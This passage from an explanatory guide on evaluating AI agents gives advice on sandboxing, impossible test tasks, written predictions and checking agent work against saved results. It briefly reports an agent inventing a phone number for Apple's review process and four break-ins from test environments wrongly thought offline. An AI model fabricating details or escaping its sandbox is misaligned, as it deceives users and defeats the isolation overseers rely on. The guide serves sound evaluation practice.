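| Rare failures | Very little, even after a thousand sessions | Replays of very large numbers of real sessions, incident counts with a known total |
| Conduct of unreleased models | Almost nothing | Outside evaluators with access, detailed reports of internal incidents |
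| Behaviour of large groups | Almost nothing | Controlled experiments with many agents, investigations based on full records |

Users can do most to improve the first three rows, for example by writing down predictions before a trial. Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve of their coauthors to do this, and nine of the eleven who answered one question expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The agents resolved nearly all of these errors. Without a written record, those people could easily have remembered being less pessimistic.

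Harder tasks are more informative, but the user has to be able to judge the answer. A problem the user has solved but never published works well, and is a small version of the test with the conference papers. The user could also include some impossible tasks without warning the agent, and see whether it says they can't be done. In the earlier invented example, 14 such tasks gave the user as much information as 7,000 ordinary sessions.

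Longer runs need a separate machine or sandbox with copies of files, no real passwords, a spending limit and no internet access unless the task requires it. The user should test the isolation before starting, since Anthropic's four break-ins began with test environments that people wrongly believed were offline.

Afterwards, the user should check the work itself and not just the agent's summary, for example by running the code, opening the sources and comparing the reported numbers with the saved results. The records of what the agent did are worth reading even when the job succeeds. In the App Store project, the records showed that the agent had invented a phone number for Apple's review process.

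*Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* also recommends doing a practice run, recording every human intervention and reporting the cost. With those records, a user can repeat the trial when the next model comes out. Each repeat should include some tasks that are still too hard for the new model.
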